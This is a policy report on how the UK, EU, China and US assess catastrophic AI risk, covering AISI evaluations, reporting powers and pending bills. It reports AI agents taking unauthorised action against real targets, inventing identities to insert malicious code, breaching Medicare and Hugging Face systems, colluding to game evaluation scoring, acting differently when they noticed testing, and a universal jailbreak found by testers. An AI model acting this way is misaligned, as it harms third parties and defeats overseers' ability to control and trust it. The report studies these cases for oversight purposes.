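AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, aimed at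 industrial control systems.

The apparent doubling from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 could be luck, because ten attempts is a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 7% to 65% for 3 in 10 and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The success on the second simulation is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

Long attacks also have an awkward mathematical property. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, the chance of finishing would be

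P(all 32 steps) = *p*³²

where *p* is the chance of completing one step. A 30% completion rate requires *p* to be about 96.3%, and a 60% rate requires about 98.4%. A gain of two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks. An agency that counted only completed attacks might see nothing for years and then a sudden jump, so it should also count the steps, as AISI does.

AISI cautions that Mythos Preview began with access to the network, that no one was defending the network, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but it cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

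### Measuring the pace

AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon" for cyber tasks, which is the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability. The length is the time a human expert would take. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the horizon *H* doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months

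*H*(*t*) = *H*(0) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first estimate implies an 8-fold increase in task length and the second about a 34-fold increase, so three months of new evidence changed the projection by a factor of about four. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. AISI warns against treating its curve as a prediction.

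Leaving out any one model moves the estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months AISI calculated from software tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. The weak point is the shortage of hard tasks. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process, so the test cannot measure how much longer its horizon is.

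AISI is now building harder simulations with active defences. Any agency that must report trends every year would need to budget for the same work. Otherwise, its graph would flatten once models could complete its hardest tests, and a careless reader might think progress had stopped.

### Novices with a virus protocol

In biology, AISI has compared people working with and without a model, a comparison that a written test cannot replace. It asked non-experts to write a protocol, or set of laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people using frontier models as for people using only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If one in ten people in the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would imply that about one in three succeeded with a model.

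A feasible protocol still has to be carried out in a laboratory. AISI reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks too, but its trends report gives no success rates for that work, so outsiders cannot judge how large the effect is.

The institute also tries to break the safeguards meant to prevent such help. It has found a "universal jailbreak", a method that works across many forbidden requests, for every system it has tested. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The increase shows real progress by the developers, at least on biological misuse, the area they defend best. Neither kind of test measures how many people want to make a virus, or how many would die from one.

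### Early signs of losing control

AISI cannot test for a catastrophic loss of control, so it tests for abilities that such an event would require. One is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. A test set called RepliBench breaks this into parts, such as obtaining computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

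The 60% is an average over separate tasks, but to escape, a model would have to complete them in sequence undetected. AISI found models were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% at each of two later ones. Its average is 60%, but its chance of completing all four is about 7%. AISI considered real-world success unlikely at the time.

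RepliBench is more informative when models fail. AISI argues that a model that cannot perform the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but that passing all of them would not prove that it can. An agency could therefore use low scores to rule out this danger for a while. As scores rise, the agency can no longer do so, and it still has no estimate of the risk.

Reassuring results can also mislead because a model might deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. If the records were independent, the true rate of such open reasoning would be below about 0.11% with 95% confidence, but a model could still sandbag without writing about it. In a few cases, models noticed that AISI was testing them and acted differently.

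More direct evidence of how models behave came from an accident in July 2026. AISI ran one cyber evaluation 122 times with live internet access and the models' usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real targets, according to *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026). One agent invented several online identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. The 8% rate under those conditions is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the accident means that a government testing dangerous models needs secure facilities of its own.

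AISI has also begun to assess gradual disruption. It classified more than 1,000 public software tools that connect AI agents to financial services, and found that new ones increasingly let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading data. The count is based on what publishers claim their tools do and doesn't measure how much people use them. Even so, it takes little effort and tracks one small part of the handover of decisions to machines.

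### From measurement to judgement

The trends report says it should not be treated as a forecast. It describes a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control as uncertain but serious enough to watch closely. Geoffrey Irving, who put the danger at about 50%, became AISI's chief scientist, but the institute has not adopted his figure.

AISI went further in November 2026 with *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a four-page warning from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Burnham read the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they based this partly on companies' growing use of AI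 to build their next models, and wrote that there was no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

This official judgement about loss of control led Burnham to announce a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and to promise to seek an international agreement through the G20, as set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But the passages he quoted contain no probability. "Could" might mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance, and those would justify very different policies. British intelligence analysts already have a standard scale for this, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35% and "likely" 55% to 75%. AISI could use the same scale without claiming more precision than it has.

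The letter was also an easy test of AISI's independence. AISI is part of a government department, and the Prime Minister it warned was willing to listen and asked it to publish. Nobody knows whether its directors could have sent the same letter to a leader who thought the danger was a hoax.

### A register with no square for AI

Britain has another assessment that does require numbers. Officials compile the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a shorter version, the National Risk Register. They describe a reasonable worst case for each risk, then score its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5. In the 2023 register, the likelihood scale was:

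| Score | Chance of the worst case within the assessment period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The register's impact score combines deaths, injuries, economic cost and other harms. More than 1,000 deaths in the UK is enough to put a risk in the highest category for deaths. A severe pandemic and human extinction would both get the top score of 5, so Parliament could not learn from the register how much worse extinction would be.

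AI has no score of its own because the register treats it as a chronic driver of other risks, not as a possible emergency. According to Mengesha and colleagues, novel dangers stay off the register because officials exclude emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below one in 100,000 per year.

Existing estimates of AI risk are well above the lower limit. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year if the danger is constant, roughly 1,000 times the limit. Over two years it is 2.1%, which would score 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2% by 2100, for slow progress, is about 0.05% over two years and would score 1. So officials could put AI on the grid, but its position would depend on whose estimate they accepted. People who expect the danger to arrive later would also object to spreading the risk evenly over the years.

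Britain has started to supplement the register with a method that avoids this choice. The National Capabilities Assessment examines how well the government could respond to emergencies, and in 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. It could show that nobody is ready to shut down an escaped model, even if people disagree about how likely an escape is.

### The international scientific report

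Governments at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023 agreed to support a shared review of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published on 3 February 2026. Its advisory panel has members nominated by more than 30 countries and by bodies including the EU, the OECD and the UN, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

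The panel comments on drafts, but the writers control the content. This differs from the main UN climate reports, whose summaries governments approve line by line. A country that dislikes a finding about AI cannot block it, but it can ignore the report more easily because it never agreed to the wording. The writers make no policy recommendations and run no tests of their own.

They concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working for long periods without human help. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use. They described the range of expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control without choosing a figure. That is an honest account of the field, but much like RAND's 2024 assessment, it gives legislators no single estimate of the risk.

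The report was also soon out of date. Two months after it came out, Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bengio's team had already published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report.

### What Europe makes companies assess

The EU's AI Act places the first duty to assess risk on developers. It classes some general-purpose models as having "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Systemic risk is far broader than extinction and covers serious effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

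A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can comply with the Act. A company that does not sign must show another way that it complies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with Chinese and American rules. Signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They divide each risk into tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest tier. They must report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure within two days.

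The requirement to estimate dates is unusual because it makes companies give a regulator a forecast. But the forecast is only of capability, so a company can comply without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine, which also applies to refusing to hand over information, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI has no comparable powers. But the Commission has no duty to combine what it learns into a public estimate of the risk, and its officials still start from assessments the companies write.

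### Emergency planning in China

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the country's top leaders that China should set up technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response for AI.

In September 2025, TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, issued emergency guidelines that divide incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. They set out what AI service providers should do before, during and after an incident. The committee also added preventing loss of control to the principles of its broader, non-binding safety framework.

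China's binding rules are narrower. Since 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers discrimination, reliability and respect for "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues find that such measures deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and they recommend compulsory evaluations of catastrophic risk. Chinese regulators thus have the right, which AISI lacks, to examine a model before its public release, but they mostly use it to assess risks other than catastrophic ones. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results.

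The World Internet Conference published a more recent report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, in 2026. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The report calls the conditions that could trigger catastrophic and existential risks "insufficiently understood" and recommends studying them in advance. It also reviewed 24 countries' preparations and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Its writers state that they represent no country's position, so the report is evidence of what Chinese specialists and companies will publicly endorse, but only indirect evidence of the Chinese government's views.

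### Where the assessments stop

A government that pays for the staff and gets access can test frontier models and track their progress. AISI has done both, and has published enough about its methods and doubts for outsiders to challenge its results. If it had legal powers like the Commission's, it would not have to rely on the companies' voluntary cooperation. If Congress required a yearly report of this kind, American officials could follow AISI's example.

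None of these bodies appears to have published a probability of an AI catastrophe or of human extinction. This is not strong evidence that the task is impossible, because nobody ordered them to try. AISI chooses its own measures, and the international report was written to summarise existing research. Entries in the British register do need a likelihood, but officials left AI off the grid. An American agency required to estimate the risk would have no foreign model for that part of its report.

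It would also have to connect test results to the probability of a catastrophe, a step that is missing abroad. AISI has not published a rule for how much a longer time horizon or a higher replication score should raise that probability. Until someone works out the relationship and defends it in public, two officials could read the same results and disagree about the danger as widely as Hubinger and Trump do.

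## What information would an assessor need, and can the government get it?

A few companies hold most of the evidence that could connect a test result to the chance of a catastrophe. Even Britain's well-funded testers see only the models that developers choose to show them. An assessor would also need other information, much of it in records that companies keep about their own work, and American agencies have no general right to see those records.

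### The evidence and who holds it

| Evidence | What an assessor could learn from it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | What the most capable systems can do now | The developer |
| Test results, including unpublished ones | Whether dangerous abilities are growing, and whether the published results are typical | The developer and any testers it hires |
| Logs of internal deployment | How often models act against instructions, and whether staff notice | The developer |
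| Records of incidents and near misses | How often the early stages of an accident occur | The developer, sometimes the victim |
| Security arrangements | Whether a thief could steal a model, or a model could get out | The developer and its cloud provider |
| Training compute | How much larger the next models will be | The developer, cloud providers and chip suppliers |
| Share of research done by AI | Whether progress is about to speed up | The developer |

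The logs would help most with loss of control. A run of *n* trials without misbehaviour puts a limit of about 3/*n* on the true rate, and laboratories can rarely afford enough trials to make that limit very low. A company that uses its own model all day produces the trials as a by-product. Someone still has to notice the misbehaviour, however. If the company's monitoring catches only a share *d* of it, the limit rises to

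3 / (*d* × *n*)

Suppose the logs cover ten million tasks and the monitoring has found nothing. The upper limit on the rate is three in ten million if the monitoring catches every case, but three in 100,000 if it catches only one in a hundred. An assessor would therefore need evidence of what share of cases the monitoring catches, as well as the logs.

The share of research done by AI matters because the extinction warnings of September 2026 were largely about systems that improve themselves. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast as people, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

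1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

With *k* at 10, a share of 50% makes research 1.8 times as fast and a share of 90% makes it 5.3 times as fast. The share has to be measured in working time. A company could truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code while people still spend most of their time on other things, so an assessor would need the company's definition of the share as well as the figure.

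Training compute is the easiest item to check from outside:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. An outsider who knew only that the chips ran at between 20% and 50% of capacity would estimate 1.7 to 4.3 × 10²⁶, which is precise enough for most purposes. Chip suppliers and cloud providers could confirm the number of chips, but nobody outside the company can check the logs in this way.

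### The testing agreements

The oldest American channel for this information is a set of voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets evaluators test capabilities that safeguards would otherwise block. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

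Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* explains that the centre mainly looks for hacking, biological and chemical dangers. The agreements therefore give the government some access to the first item in the table and a way to check the second. NIST's announcement also mentions "information-sharing", but it describes no duty to hand over logs or incident records. Meta was not among the five companies. The centre has no permanent basis in law, so a future Commerce Secretary could close it, and the government would lose this channel for getting information.

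### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed a second arrangement into effect on 2 June 2026. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a process with four steps:

1. Security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
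2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order states that it authorises no licensing or compulsory approval of new models. An early draft would have made the review compulsory, and the version that Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump said at the time that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, as quoted in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The 30 days of access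 in the signed order is also a maximum, so a company can take part by offering only three days.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at cyberattacks would fall below the threshold, and the government would have to rely on the Commerce Department's agreements to learn about it. The order contains no benchmark for loss of control.

Its treatment of internal deployment is a more serious gap for anyone assessing existential risk. The access period depends on a planned release, so a model that a company keeps for its own research may never reach the third step. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risks, made this objection in The Washington Times (2026) before Trump signed the order. Parikh cited METR's finding that models inside the leading companies plausibly had the "means, motive and opportunity" to run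 without human knowledge or permission.

Officials later narrowed the review further, to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026). It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and modify. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that this "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies, as quoted in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. Assessors lose less information from the exemption than it seems, because any agency can download an open model and test it after release. But a bad result would then come too late to prevent the release, and nobody can recall the model.

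The administration finished its framework for testing AI models by the start of August and has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the test results or disclose who took part. Sam Altman of OpenAI volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies that weren't briefed would find it hard to decide whether to join.

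The secrecy could also keep information from the assessor. The order lets agencies share their findings with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and does not mention Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models instead, since they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. That would improve the evidence on hacking but would not add evidence on any of the missing subjects.

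### The September accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The accord is broader in subject than the June order but gives the government less. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign it.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The controls apply during training as well, and cover biological and chemical dangers, hacking, and models' "alignment", meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems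 in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that took these promises seriously would collect much of the evidence in the table.

However, the evidence goes no further than the company's board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government. The accord also sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so an assessor who obtained two companies' audits might be unable to compare them. By November, the administration had not explained how it would supervise compliance, according to Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*.

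### What two breaches revealed

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown by about half during those 84 days.

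The 84 days include both the time the company took to discover what its agent had done and the time it then took to tell anyone. An assessor would want to know these separately, because a reporting deadline shortens only the second. If discovery took up most of the 84 days, a deadline that ran from discovery would have changed little, and the remedy is better monitoring.

The American arrangements would not have helped, because Executive Order 14409, which was already in force when the breach happened, does not require anyone to report incidents. OpenAI submitted Astra for government review that same summer, but the order did not require the company to mention the Medicare breach. Officials could have tested Astra for weeks without learning how an existing model had behaved in the real world.

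Outsiders learned far more about the attack on Hugging Face, which took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, examined what the agents did, how they reasoned and what they told one another. Most of that information could only have come from OpenAI's internal records.

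METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. An outside analyst could have seen that a company's systems had been attacked, but not whether one agent or hundreds took part, or whether they were seeking a better score or something more lasting. Those details affect how much the incident should raise an estimate of the risk of losing control. Unauthorised cooperation among hundreds of agents raises concerns that one faulty agent does not, though a narrow interest in test scores is somewhat less worrying than an attempt to escape permanently. The finding about motive is less certain than the counts because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

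The same company was involved in both cases, and no federal rule required it to open its records in either. An assessor who relies on such disclosures also cannot tell how complete they are. Ten reported incidents could be all that happened, or a tenth of them. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI confirmed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The remaining developers may have had nothing to report, or they may not have looked.

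Assessors depend on developers for evidence of misuse too, because a developer usually has to find attempts in its own usage records before anyone else can count them. Anthropic said in September that it had shut down several possible efforts to use its Claude model for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. Such attempts are direct evidence of the "threat" in the formula for risk.

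### The developers' case and the reply

Companies have reasons besides avoiding work to prefer voluntary sharing. A frontier model is worth billions of dollars, and giving it to an agency creates another place it could be stolen from. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns clients that someone might later subpoena the information about software flaws they share under the June order, and that they may not know in advance whether a model is covered because the threshold is secret.

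Developers also argue that cooperation produces better evidence than compulsion. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company's agreement would "advance the science of AI testing and evaluation", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. A company that trusts the testers can lend them engineers and remove a model's safeguards for their tests, but if it fears a penalty, it may send lawyers and answer only the question asked.

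Aviation offers some support for this. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The system has collected a very large number of near misses that might otherwise have stayed hidden. It is a good model for reporting near misses, but it operates alongside compulsory accident reporting and a regulator with inspectors, so it is weak evidence against reporting requirements.

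A company may also fear what the government will do with evidence that its model is dangerous. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the June order's role for officials in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Congressional Research Service also refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced hacking skills. A developer that volunteers evidence of danger might therefore lose sales while a quieter competitor keeps them. Companies can fairly object to how officials might use the information, and their concern makes voluntary disclosure less reliable because those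 with the most serious evidence have the most to lose by sharing it.

Disclosure might still work, according to an argument from economics. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when buyers know a seller has information, and the seller can prove what it discloses, buyers will treat silence as bad news. Every seller except the worst then has a reason to disclose. The June framework undermines the first condition. If outsiders don't know which companies took part in a review, they can't conclude anything from a company's silence about the result.

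Critics of the voluntary approach mostly want Congress to make the existing reviews compulsory. Senator Josh Hawley welcomed the June order but told Roll Call that he "would go farther", and the bill he introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, would require developers to submit to evaluation. AP compares AI with cars, which government researchers crash-test before sharing the data with the public. The comparison works only for released products, because an agency can buy a car or access to a public chatbot without asking the manufacturer, but it cannot buy a model that the company has not released.

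### The Defense Production Act

The executive branch has already tried to compel this information under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to help industry supply the military. Section 705 lets the President require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the Act. The President can also use these powers for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

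President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, models using more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected their models against theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

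The government would have received three items in the table this way: test results, security arrangements and training compute. The department did not specifically propose collecting logs of internal deployment or the share of research done by AI. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

Trump's decision did not change the Act, so a later President could issue a similar order without new legislation. But their successor could cancel it just as quickly, and most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Act is also a weak threat to a large company, since its own penalty for wilful refusal is a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The EU's maximum fine for withholding information is at least €15 million.

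Opponents of the 2023 order argued that a law about military supplies could not be used to require safety reports on commercial products. Its defenders replied that the Commerce Department had long used the same section to survey industries such as semiconductors. The order was revoked before any court settled the question. The defenders' argument is most convincing for models the armed forces depend on, and less convincing for a study of human extinction. Since 2024, courts have also had to interpret such laws for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. An explicit statute would give an annual report a much more secure legal basis.

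### Subpoenas and inspections

A subpoena is an order to produce documents or testimony. Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Morton Salt*, an agency can generally enforce one if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Federal Trade Commission also has a broader power under section 6(b) of its founding law to order companies to file special reports, even when it does not suspect wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The commission could use the same power to ask about safety practices, but it deals with competition and consumer protection, so companies could contest orders about extinction as outside its mandate.

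Congressional committees can issue subpoenas on any subject Congress could legislate on. If a company refuses to comply, the chamber can hold it in contempt, but criminal prosecution depends on the Justice Department. An administration that regarded the inquiry as part of a hoax might decline to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, which takes time.

All these tools have the same limitation for risk assessment, because a subpoena can obtain only documents that already exist. It would not make a company run a test it had avoided or keep logs it had decided to delete. The assessor also has to know what to ask for. Officials who had never heard of the Medicare breach could not have demanded records of it. A useful law would therefore need to require companies to keep certain records and report certain events, as well as allow officials to demand documents. European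 officials can already go further and evaluate a model themselves.

Inspectors could look for themselves, but the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant if the owner objected. Such a warrant is easier to get than one for a criminal search, because the agency can show that it chose the site under a neutral inspection plan instead of providing evidence of a violation there. The Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in closely regulated trades, but in 2015 it listed only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. Frontier AI is unlikely to qualify soon because it has had almost no federal regulation.

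Congress could avoid much of the problem by following the model used for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant, and operators accept them as a condition of their licences. To do the same for AI, Congress would have to create the kind of licence that the June order rules out.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Companies can claim that their training methods and test results are trade secrets, but this limits what the government may do with the information more than whether it may collect it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The government might owe compensation if it revealed data it had promised to keep secret, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Congress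 should therefore set the disclosure rules before any company files a report.

Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. This protects developers, but it could prevent an assessor in one agency from using evidence held by another. A law that divided the work among several bodies would have to explicitly authorise them to share what they collect.

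The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to say. Courts accept rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products more readily than rules that require them to give opinions. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked the part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined contested categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court did so even though the reports went to state officials.

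By the same reasoning, a law that ordered developers to state their own probability of human extinction would be vulnerable to legal challenge. A demand for logs, incident dates and test scores would be much easier to defend. It would also be more useful to an assessor, because an agency could form its own view from the records instead of relying on companies that disagree widely about the danger and have an interest in how the public sees it.

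## What would the laws and bills now on the table require?

No federal law in force in December 2026 requires frontier developers to report on catastrophic risk. Several pending bills would, and one would also require a federal official to evaluate existential risk from AI. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

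### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, and Congress has not passed it.

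Participation would be compulsory above a threshold of computing power, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips could reach in about a month. On request, a developer would have to give the Secretary:

- the system's code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model;
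- the interface engine or other implementation;
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

These are examples, so the Secretary could also ask for logs of internal deployment if the program needed them. But the bill does not require incident reports.

The duty to take part begins when a developer takes steps to start a training run, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model for its own research, as it can under Executive Order 14409. A company that refused could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. At the minimum rate, a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would take 600 days to reach the EU's maximum fine. The bill does not require a model to pass any test, so a developer that took part and handed over what the Secretary requested could release a model even if its test results were alarming.

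The testing comes closer to risk assessment than most of the work at the Commerce Department's centre. The program would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents" for each system, as well as on what the system can do. Its red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, would have skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies. Much of the work would be classified.

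Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan would have to include an evaluation of the potential for tested systems to escape human oversight, approach superintelligence and "pose existential risks to humanity", along with options for dealing with any imminent danger. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year until the program ended, which would happen after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would receive the plan and about six updates in less time than the 2022 Act allows between two reports.

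The bill imposes only a loose duty to assess existential risk. It does not define the term, and it requires an evaluation of "potential" but not a probability, a time period or a statement of confidence. A Secretary could comply by writing that the potential is deeply uncertain. The yearly update must add new data and lessons but need not repeat the evaluation. The plan also focuses on tested systems, while the September 2026 warnings were about systems nobody has built yet. Another clause partly fills this gap by requiring the program to help Congress judge whether AI systems now under control could reach superintelligence.

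The first deadline is tight. If the Secretary took all 90 days to set up the program, staff would have 270 days to test the models and write the plan. By comparison, RAND's review of published literature came out 22 months after the 2022 Act became law.

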